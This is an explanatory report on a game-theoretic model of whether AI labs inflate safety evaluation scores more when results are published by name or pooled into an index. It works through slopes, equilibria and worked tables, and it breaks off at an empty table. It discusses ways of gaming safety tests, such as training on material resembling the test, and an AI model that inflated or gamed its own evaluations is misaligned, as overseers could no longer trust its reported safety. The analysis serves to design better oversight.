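# Publishing competing AI labs' safety results separately or as one pooled index

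## The question, the labs and the model

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models for safety and publish some of the results. The audience (customers, regulators, investors and the public) uses the results to judge how safe each lab's models are. The publisher, which may be a regulator, an industry body or an independent tester, can release the results in two ways. Separate disclosure gives each lab's result under the lab's name, while a pooled index gives only one combined figure, usually the average.

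Suppose labs A and B score 70 and 50 out of 100 on the same safety test. The publisher can print both scores or only their average, 60. Each lab can also spend resources to raise its own score without making its model safer. This is inflation, which game theorists usually call distortion. Which form of publication gives each lab more reason to inflate?

It isn't obvious whether labs inflate their scores more when results are published separately or pooled. A lab that reports under its own name gets all the credit for an extra point, which suggests that separate publication makes inflation worse. In a two-lab average, the same point raises the published figure by only half a point. But readers may also trust an average more than a single score, in which case that half point would change their opinions more than half a point on a single score would. Answering the question requires an account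 of how readers form opinions from scores and how labs act once they know this.

### What a lab knows and its readers don't

A safety evaluation result is a number that summarizes how a model behaved on a set of test tasks, such as the share of dangerous requests it refused. The number depends on how safe the model is, but also on which version the lab tested, how closely the training data resembled the test, how the graders marked the answers, and luck. Readers see only the number, although the lab can see most of what affected it.

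*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, gives two examples of the gap. OpenAI funded the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and agreed with the benchmark's makers to keep the partnership quiet until the release of its o3 model. Only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but readers of the o3 score had no way to check, and at first they didn't know there was anything to check. The second example is a suspicion that developers pick training examples that closely resemble the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, which would have much the same effect as memorising the test. Both benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but the same methods would raise a safety score just as well.

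Outside inspection can only partly verify a lab's safety claims. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Brundage points out that safety claims are hard to check even for cars, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal. With AI, the information that would prove a claim may also give away trade secrets or weaken security. A lab that lets auditors in could still mislead them by choosing which model to show them.

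### Games, beliefs and equilibrium

Economists treat a situation like this as a game, which consists of players, the choices open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do given what it knows. Here the labs choose how much to inflate their safety results, and the audience then judges how safe each lab is.

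The audience does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose readers start out thinking that half of all labs are safe. A safe lab scores 70 or more nine times in ten, and an unsafe lab three times in ten. Out of 100 labs, 45 safe ones and 15 unsafe ones reach 70, so a reader who sees a score of 70 or more should put the chance that the lab is safe at 45 out of 60, or 75%. If the unsafe labs learn to inflate their scores until they also reach 70 nine times in ten, that chance falls back to 50%, and reaching 70 no longer helps readers tell safe labs from unsafe ones.

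An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions, which Sobel (2007) sets out in the survey *Signaling Games*. The informed player does the best it can given how the audience will respond, the audience responds as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the strategy the informed player actually uses. So in equilibrium the audience knows how much labs typically inflate their results and allows for it. Anyone who argues that labs fool their readers year after year has to explain why the readers don't learn to correct for the inflation.

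### Four ways to influence an audience

People use "signalling" loosely for almost anything a lab does to look safe, and they tend to mix up four things that lead to different predictions.

Signalling, in the strict sense, is when a sender who knows its own quality takes a costly action from which others infer that quality. The classic model is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Workers have a productivity of either 1 or 2, and employers can't tell which. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so takes the 1 instead. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so studies. Employers are therefore right to infer productivity from education, even though education doesn't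 raise productivity in this model.

For lab A, the equivalent would be to invite outside experts to attack its model for a month and pay them for every flaw they find. This would cost little if the model is safe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists similar actions for AI, including public commitments to test models and large investments in testing facilities. Such actions are informative only under what Spence calls his critical assumption, that the action costs less for senders of higher quality. Otherwise, all senders invest the same amount in the action and the audience learns nothing from it.

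Signal jamming is a hidden, costly action that shifts a signal others are trying to learn from. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) introduced the term. In its model, a new firm uses its current profit to judge whether to stay in a market, and an established rival cuts into that profit to distort that judgment. The rival has nothing to signal about itself, because everyone already knows what kind of firm it is.

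Inflation of a safety score fits this description. Suppose, leaving luck aside, that A and B have true scores of 65 and 45, and that each has secretly added 5 points. Readers who expect this inflation subtract 5 points and recover the true scores. Both labs still have a reason to keep inflating. If A alone stopped, it would score 65, and readers would subtract the usual 5 points and put it at 60.

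A sender in a jamming model may or may not know its own quality, and when it does, jamming is harder to tell apart from signalling. In Rasmusen (1997), the established firm privately knows the size of the market, and the outcome can look like either one, depending on the model's numbers. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) combines the two over time. An agent that knows its own type secretly manipulates a noisy measure of its performance, while an investor or employer decides when to end the relationship. Too much transparency can slow learning in this model, because the agent changes its manipulation in response. Publishing more detail therefore may not always leave readers better informed.

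Voluntary disclosure covers results that a lab can withhold but can't fake, such as a score that an independent institute has measured and signed. Suppose such scores are equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70, and publishing is free. If every lab kept quiet, readers would assume the average of 50, so a lab with a 70 would publish. Readers would then assume that a silent lab had a 30 or a 50, an average of 40, so a lab with a 50 would publish too. Readers would then conclude that any lab still silent had a 30. Sobel credits this unravelling argument to Grossman and to Milgrom, and notes that it requires the discloser and the audience to agree on which results are better.

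The last case is cheap talk, a message nobody can check, such as lab B's announcement that it takes safety very seriously. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, distinguishes cheap talk from signalling by how each affects the sender's payoff. A signalling action changes the payoff directly, while a cheap talk message matters only through how the audience responds. Cheap talk can work when the two sides' interests partly agree. But if every lab, safe or unsafe, wants readers to think as well of it as possible, every lab will make whichever announcement impresses them most, and sensible readers will ignore it. Sobel gives this as the reason talk alone can't replace a diploma as a signal in the labour market.

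### The model

The model that follows is one of signal jamming by labs that know their own safety. Each lab's published result is

y = q + x + ε

where q is the lab's true safety, x its inflation and ε (epsilon) the measurement noise, meaning the luck of the particular test. The numbers in the table serve only as an example. Nobody has measured them for real labs.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
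|---|---|---|---|
| q | true safety | how safe the lab's model really is | average 55 |
| σ² | variance of true safety | how widely labs differ in true safety | 100 |
| σε² | variance of noise | how much luck moves a result | 100 |
| ρ | correlation | how closely the labs' true safety levels move together | 0 to 1 |
| x | inflation | hidden points added to the result | the lab chooses it |
| w | stake | what a one-point rise in the audience's estimate is worth to the lab | 1 |
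| k | inflation cost | how steeply the cost of inflating rises | 0.1 |
| s | slope | how far the audience's estimate of a lab moves when that lab's own result rises by one point | follows from the rest |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture. A variance of 100 means a standard deviation of 10 points. Since the model assumes bell-shaped (normal) distributions, about two thirds of labs have a true safety within one standard deviation of the mean, between 45 and 65.

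Correlation would come from what the labs have in common, such as similar training methods, shared research and staff who move between them. At ρ = 0, B's result gives no information about A. At ρ = 1, two labs with the same average and variance are equally safe, and if both also inflate their results equally, the whole gap between 70 and 50 is due to luck.

The slope takes more explaining, and it matters most. Readers who see a high score know that part of it is probably luck, so they move their estimate only part of the way. For a single lab on its own, the slope is the share of the variation in results that comes from true safety:

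s = σ² / (σ² + σε²)

With the example numbers, the slope is 100/200, or 0.5. Readers expect a result of 60 (55 for average safety plus 5 for the usual inflation). A result of 70 is 10 points higher, so they raise their estimate of the lab's safety by 5, from 55 to 60. With a more precise test, say one with a noise variance of 25, the slope would be 0.8, and a result 10 points above expectations would raise their estimate by 8.

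Inflating by x costs a lab kx²/2, so doubling the inflation quadruples the cost. The first points are easy, perhaps a kinder choice of prompts. Later ones take more work and carry a greater risk that somebody notices. The lab's payoff is w times the audience's estimate of its safety, minus this cost. One more point of inflation brings in w × s and costs about kx, so the lab keeps going until the two are equal:

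x = ws/k

For the single lab, that gives 1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points, which is what readers had allowed for, so their beliefs match the lab's behaviour. The lab spends 1.25 (0.1 × 25 / 2) and gains nothing on average. Since w and k are the same whether results are published by name or as an index, comparing the two only requires comparing their slopes.

True safety, q, doesn't appear in the formula for x. A lab at 65 and a lab at 45 face the same cost and the same gain from an extra point, so they inflate by the same amount, and the audience can't tell from that amount which is safer. Spence's critical assumption excludes this case, so inflation here is jamming rather than signalling, even though the labs know their own quality. This result depends on the cost being the same for safe and unsafe labs, and on the equilibrium in which the audience's estimate is a straight line in the results. With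 informed labs, there might be other equilibria.

The results also depend on four other assumptions. The labs choose how much to inflate their results at the same time and in secret. Luck on one lab's test is independent of luck on the other's. Everyone knows w, k, ρ and the variances. Each lab cares only about the audience's estimate of that lab. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, since a lab that competes for customers also gains when its rival looks worse.

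### An index is different from an anonymised list

A publisher that wants to shield individual labs can print the results without names instead of averaging them. A list of "70, 50" shows that one lab did much worse than the other, but an index of 60 could come from 70 and 50, 60 and 60, or 90 and 30. A regulator who worries mostly about the least safe lab would much prefer the list.

In this model, publishing the two labs' results as an anonymous list gives the labs the same incentive to inflate them as publishing only the average, as long as readers think equally well of both labs beforehand. (This is derived from the model's symmetry and is not a published result.) If the list shows a 70 and a 50, a reader thinks lab A is equally likely to have got either. The reader's estimate for A is therefore midway between the estimates for those two cases. That midpoint depends only on the sum of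 the results, which the reader can also work out from the average, so an extra point earns a lab the same under either form. This no longer holds if the labs have different reputations, because readers will then guess that the 70 belongs to the lab they already trusted more.

In the older papers, Spence uses "indices" differently, to mean traits that a person can't change.

### Where the model comes from

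The model comes from work on career concerns in the economics of reputation, which studies employees' wish to look talented to future employers. Bengt Holmström built the original version, in which a worker's output is the sum of talent, hidden effort and luck. Heinsalu (2018) later corrected some of its mathematics in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that the results held qualitatively.

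The closest published work is *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024), which models two workers with correlated talents and compares showing employers every output with showing them a combined rating. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) replaces that paper and extends the analysis to any number of workers. It distinguishes confidential ratings, where each worker's prospective employers see only that worker's rating, from public ratings, which everyone sees. Safety results are like public ratings because the same audience reads about all the labs.

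Labs differ from Yildirim's workers in two ways. The workers don't know their own talent, whereas labs know a good deal about their own safety, though in the equilibrium above this doesn't affect how much they inflate their results. Also, a worker's hidden effort is productive, so the employer wants a rating that encourages more of it, but a lab's inflation produces nothing, so a rating that "strengthens incentives" in these papers is a bad one for safety results.

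No published paper appears to have solved this problem for AI labs. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation and calls for applying existing economic results to it, but it treats the AI system under test as the strategic player, not the company that built it. Any figure for how much labs would inflate their results, whether published under their own names or in a pooled index, is therefore derived from models of other people's reputations, and nobody has yet checked it against labs.

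## When each lab's result is published under its own name

### One lab on its own

Suppose for now that A is the only lab. Readers see its score, y, but not its inflation, x, so they have to guess the inflation. Call their guess g. They expect a score of 55 + g, and for every point by which the real score beats that, they raise their estimate of A's safety by s points:

estimate = 55 + s(y − 55 − g)

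A inflates in secret, so its choice of x can't affect g. Each extra point of inflation raises the estimate by s whatever g is, so A inflates by ws/k, as before. Readers know w, s and k and can do the same calculation, so g is also ws/k. With the example numbers, x and g are both 5.

A can't escape this because it does worse if it stops inflating, or inflates by 10 points, when readers expect 5. If A inflates by 5, readers' estimate is right on average, and A loses 1.25 by inflating. If it stops, it avoids that loss, but its score falls 5 points short of what readers expected, so it loses 2.5 in their estimate. If it inflates by 10, it gains 2.5 in the estimate but loses 5 by inflating. Either change leaves A 1.25 worse off than inflating by 5.

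A would gain 1.25 if it could prove that it hadn't inflated, because readers would then have nothing to subtract. A promise not to inflate wouldn't be enough. If readers believed it and set g to zero, A could still inflate by 5 points, which would gain it 2.5 and lose it 1.25. Readers know this, so they don't believe the promise.

Holmström's worker is in the same position. Employers judge his talent by subtracting the effort they expect from his output, so working hard doesn't impress them, but slacking would make him look less talented. Heinsalu's correction adds assumptions about how much the worker dislikes effort but doesn't change this reasoning.

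A better safety test increases inflation, because readers react more strongly to a score they trust, which gives the lab more reason to push it up. If the noise variance falls to 25, the slope rises to 0.8, inflation goes from 5 points to 8, and its cost goes from 1.25 to 3.2. Readers still end up better informed, because the typical error in their estimate (its standard deviation) falls from 7.1 points to 4.5. In this model they subtract the 8 points, so the inflation wastes the lab's money but doesn't mislead them.

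A track record weakens a lab's incentive to inflate its score. Holmström's worker has less reason to impress employers once they have learned his talent, unless that talent keeps changing. In this report's model, if a lab's safety stays fixed and it cares only about its next score, the slope falls from 1/2 on the first result to 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third, and inflation falls from 5 points to 3.3 and then 2.5. But labs keep releasing new models, and an old result is weaker evidence about a new model, so the incentive probably never fades that far.

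All this assumes that every reader allows for inflation. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies senders whose readers include some who believe what they read. Suppose a fifth of A's readers take its score at face value, so their estimate rises by one point for each extra point in the score. The average slope is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and A inflates its score by 6 points. Careful readers subtract the 6 points, while credulous readers overrate A by 6 points on average.

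A larger share of credulous readers doesn't always lead to more inflation. In one example from Kartik and colleagues, a stock analyst can lie at no cost and wants the market's average response to be too high by a fixed amount, say 5 points. Only credulous investors respond to the lie, so the analyst has to inflate by 25 points if they make up a fifth of the market, but by only 10 if they make up half. The analyst wants a fixed amount of error, whereas a lab in the report's model always wants a higher estimate and stops inflating only because of the cost.

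### When the lab knows its own safety

Unlike Holmström's worker, a lab has a fair idea of its own quality. This knowledge doesn't change how much it inflates its score as long as readers' estimate of its quality is linear in the score, because an extra point is then worth the same to every lab.

The effect of private knowledge is easiest to see without noise. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analyses a sender who knows its own type (here, its safety), reports a type to a receiver, and faces a penalty that grows as the report gets further from the truth. The penalty could come from the work of faking the evidence, from audits that might catch the lie, or from a dislike of lying. Kartik looks for separation, where each type sends a different report, so the receiver can work out the truth.

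Let b(q) be the inflation of a lab with safety q, so its score is q + b(q). To pass for a lab one point safer, it must match that lab's score, which is higher by 1 + b′, where b′ is the rate at which inflation rises with safety. One extra point of score therefore buys only 1/(1 + b′) points of estimate. Setting the value of that against the marginal cost, kb, gives

(1 + b′) · k · b = w

If there is no lowest or highest level of safety, then in the simplest solution every lab inflates its result by the same amount. Then b′ is zero and b = w/k, or 10 points with the example numbers. This is the earlier formula, x = ws/k, with a slope of 1. Readers subtract 10 and know each lab's safety exactly. A lab at 60 that posted 60 would save 5 in costs, but readers would put it at 50, leaving it 5 worse off overall.

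If there is a lowest level, say 30, a lab at that level has no reason to inflate. Readers will recognise it as the least safe in any case, and they can't think it any worse than 30. Inflation therefore starts at zero and rises with safety:

b′ = (w/k − b)/b

Kartik and colleagues solve this equation for their own example. With the numbers used here, a lab at 32 inflates by about 5 points, one at 38 by about 8, one at 44 by 9 and one at 66 by 9.9. Inflation rises steeply at first because the first bit carries almost no penalty. Readers must therefore give little credit for an extra point near the floor, or every lab there would claim more. They do so only if scores rise much faster than safety does. Other separating equilibria can exist in which even the lowest type inflates, but economists usually choose the one in which it doesn't.

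So knowledge matters here, but only for labs near the bottom. The safer labs all inflate by nearly w/k.

### Scores with a ceiling, and pass marks

A ceiling on scores causes more trouble than a floor. If a test measures the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, no lab can score above 100%. Kartik shows that scores then cannot fully separate labs by safety, at least when safer labs never make lower claims than less safe ones. Full separation would require each lab to post a higher score than the labs just below it, but because every lab inflates its score, scores reach 100% before the safest labs can be separated. In the equilibria he studies, the less safe labs separate and the safest ones cluster at the top.

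Suppose safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, with w/k still 10. Applying Kartik's general conditions to this report's payoffs then puts the cutoff at about 84. If a lab at 84 posts 94, readers estimate its safety at 84. If it posts 100, they estimate 92, the average for all the labs that post 100. The lab gains exactly as much from the extra 8 points as it loses from the extra inflation. Labs below 84, except those near zero, add about 10 points, which readers can subtract. All the labs above 84 post 100, so a reader who sees 100 can't tell a lab at 85 from one at 99. No lab posts a score between 94 and 100. When labs lose less by inflating their scores, more of them post 100.

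This damage differs in kind from the 5 points in the first model, because here readers lose information. It also affects the comparison between the safest labs, which is probably the one a careful customer wants most.

Pass marks also break the result that every lab inflates equally. Bring back the noise, and suppose a regulator licenses any lab that scores 70 or more. The licence is worth 20 to a lab, and nothing else about the score matters. An extra point now helps only if it lifts the lab over the line, which depends on how close the lab already is. With k still 0.1, the model gives these amounts:

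| What the lab knows about its safety | Inflation |
|---|---|
| It is at 45 | 0.4 points |
| It is at 65 | 7.7 points |
| It is at 85 | 1.9 points |
| Only that labs average 55, with a standard deviation of 10 | 4.2 points |

Labs that don't know how safe they are all inflate their results by the same 4.2 points, which anyone can subtract. Once they do know, the inflation is concentrated among labs just under the pass mark. Labs that the regulator would have wanted to examine further then get licences more often than they would under the same pass mark without inflation. Subtracting 4 points from every result doesn't correct this, because it takes too much from the labs at 45 and 85 and too little from the one at 65.

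### Adding the second lab

Now let B publish as well, with the ceiling and the pass mark gone. If the two labs' safety levels are correlated, readers can use B's score to judge A. Yildirim works out how much weight they put on each score when they can see both. For two labs with the same variances, the weight on a lab's own result is

s = [σ²(σ² + σε²) − ρ²σ⁴] / [(σ² + σε²)² − ρ²σ⁴]

With σ² = σε², as in the example, this simplifies to (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²).

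An easier way to get the same number is to imagine that readers look at B's score first. If ρ is 0.5, B's score reduces the variance of their beliefs about A's safety from 100 to 87.5. When they then look at A's own score, the single-lab formula gives a slope of 87.5/187.5, or 0.467. If ρ is 1, B's score is as informative as an earlier test of A, so the variance falls to 50 and the slope to 50/150, or 0.333. Readers who already know more about A learn less from A's own score, so A has less to gain by inflating it.

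The table applies this to the two scores from the start, 70 for A and 50 for B. The slopes come from Yildirim's formula, and the other columns come from the report's model.

| Correlation ρ | Slope s | Inflation per lab | Cost per lab | Estimates of A and B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 60.0 and 50.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 4.7 | 1.09 | 58.5 and 51.9 | 6.8 |
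| 1 | 0.333 | 3.3 | 0.56 | 56.1 and 56.1 | 5.8 |

Correlation both reduces inflation and makes the estimates more accurate, while a more precise test doesn't do both. But the effect is small at moderate correlation. When the correlation is halfway to that of identical labs, inflation is only a third of a point lower. Adding more labs has a larger effect. With ten equally safe labs, the slope is 1/11 and each lab inflates by 0.9 points. Pooling reduces inflation only if an index gives a smaller slope than separate publication does.

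Yildirim regards the same effect as a problem, because the hidden action in his model is useful work. When one worker does well, employers also think better of a similar colleague, and the worker gets no reward for improving the colleague's reputation. He proposes showing each employer only the result of the worker it might hire, which brings effort back to the single-worker level. For safety results, though, one table that shows every reader all the named results is better than separate reports. If A's customers saw only A's score and B's customers saw only B's, both labs would go back to inflating their scores by 5 points.

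Rivalry strengthens the effect. At ρ = 0.5, a surprise point on A's score also raises the estimate of B by 0.13. (Yildirim's draft prints a different formula for this second weight, apparently by mistake, but that weight doesn't affect his workers' incentives.) Suppose A minds each point that B gains half as much as it values a point of its own. The net gain from an extra point is then 0.467 − 0.067 = 0.40, and A inflates by 4 points instead of 4.7. If the labs are equally safe and A cares only about being ahead, it doesn't inflate at all, because readers rate the two labs the same whatever the scores are. But competition may also raise the stake w, which would push inflation back up, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

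### Does the argument survive when labs know their safety?

It does with straight-line estimates, for the same reason as before. Other evidence suggests the argument holds more widely. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies a sender who can falsify private information at a cost and a receiver who also gets information from another source. When that outside information is better, there is less wasteful signalling, more types of sender can distinguish themselves, and both sides gain.

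Their explanation is that a lab that lies about its model's safety expects outside evidence to move readers back towards what the lab privately believes. Say a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is safe, but has convinced its readers that the chance is 80%. An outside test then gives the right answer four times in five. A good result would move the readers to 94% and a bad one to 50%. The lab thinks the two results are equally likely, so it expects its readers to end up at 72% on average, which means losing over a quarter of the 30 points it gained by lying. With a perfect test, it would expect to lose all 30. A rival's score can serve as the outside test if the two labs have enough in common.

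In the older work on several firms signalling at once, how much the firms have in common matters a great deal. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) name George Mailath's 1989 model as one of the standard ones. In it, each firm has private information about its own costs, and its rivals try to infer those costs from what it does. The firms distort their behaviour to soften later competition. In a two-period version, *Information Acquisition, Signaling and Learning in Duopoly* (Jeitschko, Liu and Wang, 2016), they distort their first-period prices. These firms are trying to influence each other and not a reading public, but the result is a useful warning that having several signallers doesn't by itself stop any of them from distorting.

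In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, Bagwell and Ramey (1991) reach the opposite result by assuming instead that the established firms all know the same fact, a cost common to the whole industry. A possible entrant watches each firm's price to learn that cost. The firms can't coordinate a deception, and prices end up undistorted. The equivalent for labs would be two equally safe models and a test without noise. If one lab posts 65 and the other 60, readers can treat both scores as 60, and the lab that inflated its score gains nothing.

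The report's model doesn't approach that result as the noise shrinks. With ρ = 1 and almost no noise, the slope is close to 0.5, so each lab still inflates by about 5 points, compared with 10 for a lab on its own. Without noise, a gap between the scores proves that somebody has cheated, and readers can believe the lower score. But with even a little noise, readers attribute the gap to luck and average the two scores, so a lab still gains half a point from each extra point it reports. Real safety tests are noisy and real labs aren't equally safe, so a rival's named result should reduce inflation but not end it.

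## When the results are pooled into one index

If the publisher prints only the average of A's and B's results, without names, each point A adds to its own result raises the index by only half a point. Pooling therefore increases inflation only if readers respond more than twice as strongly to a point on the index as to a point on a named score. This never happens if the two labs start out equally well known.

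### Splitting the results into an average and a gap

The scores of 70 and 50 can also be written as an average of 60, with A 10 points above it, which is easier to work with. When the labs' scores have equal variances, the average and A's gap from it are statistically independent, so readers can learn from each one separately. The average measures how safe the labs are as a group, and the gap shows how A compares with the group.

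Take n labs with the same variances, any two of which have correlation ρ. The single-lab formula from earlier gives the share of the variation in the average that comes from true safety:

s₊ = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / [σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) + σε²]

It also gives the same share for a lab's distance from the average:

s₋ = σ²(1 − ρ) / [σ²(1 − ρ) + σε²]

When A inflates by one point, the average rises by 1/n, and A's distance from the average rises by the remaining (n − 1)/n. Readers who see the names respond to both:

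separate slope = [s₊ + (n − 1)s₋] / n

Readers who see only the index can respond only to the average:

pooled slope = s₊ / n

Pooling therefore removes the part of the incentive that comes from comparing labs. That part is never negative, so no lab inflates its results more under the index as long as the variances are equal. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves Holmström's model by the same method. The formulas for labs are derived by that method and are not a published finding.

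With two labs, the usual variances and ρ = 0.5, s₊ is 0.6 and s₋ is 0.333. Readers trust the index more than a single score, moving their estimate by 0.6 for each point on the index, compared with 0.5 for a lab on its own. But a one-point rise in A's score raises the index by half a point, so A's slope is 0.30, down from 0.467 when the scores are published with names. To keep A's slope at 0.467, readers would have to move their estimate by 0.93 for each point on the index.

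The table compares publishing the labs' results separately with publishing them as one pooled index. Its last two columns give the share of the variance in each lab's safety that readers can explain from the results. This share is 0 if readers learn nothing and 1 if they learn each lab's safety exactly.

| Correlation ρ | Slope, named | Slope, pooled | Inflation, named | Inflation, pooled | Explained, named | Explained, pooled |
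|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.30 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.533 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Correlation between the labs' safety reduces inflation when the publisher names the labs but increases it under an index. Readers who see named results judge A partly by B's result, so A gains less by inflating its own. Under an index, a higher correlation makes the average better evidence about A, so A gains more by raising it. The two forms are equivalent at ρ = 1, where any gap between the labs' results is luck and readers lose nothing useful when it is hidden.

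The cost of inflation is quadratic, so each lab's cost falls by a larger proportion than inflation does. At ρ = 0.5, inflation falls by about a third, while each lab's cost falls by more than half, from 1.09 to 0.45.

Pooling reduces inflation more when there are more labs. With ten labs at ρ = 0.5, each lab inflates its result by 3.8 points when results are published by name and by 0.8 points when they are pooled. As the number of labs grows, pooled inflation shrinks towards zero because each lab has almost no influence on the average. Named inflation levels off at 3.3 points because A's own result remains the only direct evidence of how A differs from its rivals, however many of them publish.

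Readers who take results at face value also overrate the labs less with an index. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (2015) studies senders who report to a centre, which averages the reports mechanically and acts on the result. If a regulator read safety results that way and took the index as each lab's true safety, each extra point A reported would raise the regulator's rating of A by half a point, compared with a full point if results were published separately. The labs would inflate their results by 5 points under the index and by 10 if published separately, and the regulator would overrate them by the same amounts. If only a fifth of readers are this trusting and ρ is 0.5, the labs inflate by 3.4 points with an index and 5.7 with separate results.

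Pass marks work in much the same way. In the earlier licence example, labs that didn't know their own safety inflated their results by 4.2 points. If the regulator instead licenses both labs when the index reaches 70 and neither when it doesn't, each lab inflates its results by about 1.8 points at ρ = 0.5.

### What readers can still learn

Pooling reduces inflation but gives readers less information. If the index is 60 and ρ is 0.5, readers estimate 56.2 for both labs. With the named scores, they would have estimated 58.5 for A and 51.9 for B. Pooling raises the typical error in their estimates from 6.8 points to 7.4, which seems a small loss of accuracy in return for less inflation.

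The loss is larger for a customer who has to choose between the labs. When results are published with the labs' names and ρ = 0.5, the lab with the higher estimate is on average 2.3 points safer than one picked at random. If the labs are unrelated, the advantage is 4 points. A pooled index of two equally well-known labs gives no advantage, because readers have the same estimate for both.

The index is better for a regulator who only wants to know whether the industry is getting safer on average. When the variances are equal, it gives the same information about average safety as the individual results, with less inflation.

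The publisher could instead keep the names and add random error to every score. In an appendix to a 2024 draft, Yildirim considers this for an employer who wants more effort from workers, and finds that with a quadratic cost, like the one used here, any added error reduces total effort. For the labs, at ρ = 0.5, the publisher would have to raise the noise variance from 100 to about 215 to bring inflation in the named scores down to the index's 3 points. The scores would then explain only 0.36 of the variance in each lab's safety, compared with 0.45 for the index. But a customer choosing between the labs would still gain 1.7 points over a random pick. Named scores with added error would therefore serve customers better than the index does, while the index would be better for readers who want a rough idea of each lab's safety.

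Another option is to publish only the gap, for instance that A scored 20 points more than B. Customers can learn as much from the gap about which lab is safer as they could from the named scores. Publishing the gap also produces less inflation than publishing the average at ρ = 0.5, because the slope is s₋/2, or 0.167. Yildirim's 2024 draft opens with an extreme example. A manager hires two people of identical but unknown ability and promises to tell future employers only the difference in their performance. Neither has any reason to work hard, because employers can't learn anything about their ability from the difference.

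### What each lab wants readers to believe

The gap looks good partly because each lab has so far cared only about its own estimate. Labs that compete for the same customers care about the gap. Suppose each of two labs values its own estimate minus γ times its rival's, where γ is 0 for a lab that ignores its rival and 1 for a lab that cares only about its lead.

With names, an extra point for A raises readers' estimate of A by (s₊ + s₋)/2 and their estimate of B by (s₊ − s₋)/2. With an index, both estimates rise by s₊/2. A's net gain from the point is then

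separate: [(1 − γ)s₊ + (1 + γ)s₋] / 2

pooled: (1 − γ)s₊ / 2

The table gives these net slopes at ρ = 0.5, and the slopes when the publisher prints only the gap. Multiplying a slope by 10 gives the inflation in points.

| What the lab values | Both results, named | Average only | Gap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate (γ = 0) | 0.467 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| Its own minus half its rival's (γ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
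| Its lead over its rival (γ = 1) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| The industry's average standing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

In each row the average and the gap add up to the named slope, because together they contain everything the named results do.

Pooling reduces inflation more when labs care more about beating each other. A lab that cares only about its lead doesn't inflate at all under an index, because the index can't put it ahead of an equally well-known lab. If the lead is all that matters, printing only the gap, which looked best in the first row, is no better than printing the names. Since AI labs sell similar products to many of the same customers, the second and third rows are probably more realistic than the first, though nobody has measured γ.

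In the last row, labs worry about the industry's reputation, perhaps because public alarm would bring regulation on all of them. An extra point then raises the average estimate by s₊/n whether or not the publisher names the labs. Naming them only affects how readers divide the credit among the labs, which a lab with this aim doesn't care about. Both forms therefore produce 3 points of inflation.

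Comparing the two forms along a single row may be wrong, because the form of publication could change what labs care about. *From Team Spirit to Jealousy* (2005), a discussion paper on the pitfalls of too much transparency in teams, argues that information about how well a task was done can improve incentives and keep a team cooperative, and contrasts this with revealing identities. Suppose labs would ignore each other under an index but care only about their lead if named. Then the right comparison is between 3 points pooled and 3.3 named, and pooling hardly helps unless naming labs also raises the stake w.

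One lab's inflation can also raise a rival's score, for example when staff who know how to game a test change employers. Yildirim adds these spillovers to the 2026 model. If each point that A adds to its own result also adds half a point to B's, the slopes at ρ = 0.5 are 0.533 with names and 0.45 with an index. If the test is graded on a curve, so that each point A adds lowers B's result by half a point, the slopes are 0.40 and 0.15. Between equal labs, the slope is larger with names as long as inflation affects the rival's score less than the lab's own.

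### Labs with different track records

So far, we have assumed that readers are equally unsure about each lab's safety. Suppose instead that A has years of results, so readers' uncertainty about its safety has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, while B is new and its standard deviation is still 10 points. The noise is unchanged, and the two labs' safety is closely correlated (ρ = 0.9).

When the publisher names the labs, readers attribute almost any surprise in A's result to luck. Yildirim's formulas for unequal workers give A a slope of 0.006, so A hardly inflates its result. With an index, readers can't tell whose result caused a surprise. They attribute most of it to B, and because B's safety is closely tied to A's, they also revise their estimate of A a little. A's slope rises to 0.031, while B's falls from 0.498 to 0.342 because the luck in A's result makes the published figure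 a noisier measure of B.

An index one point higher than readers expected therefore raises their estimate of lab B by 0.68 and of lab A by only 0.06. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) starts from the same observation, that one joint outcome can affect each team member's reputation differently.

The next table keeps B as it is and varies how well readers know A.

| Standard deviation of A's safety | A's inflation, named | A's inflation, pooled | B's inflation, named | B's inflation, pooled | Total, named | Total, pooled |
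|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
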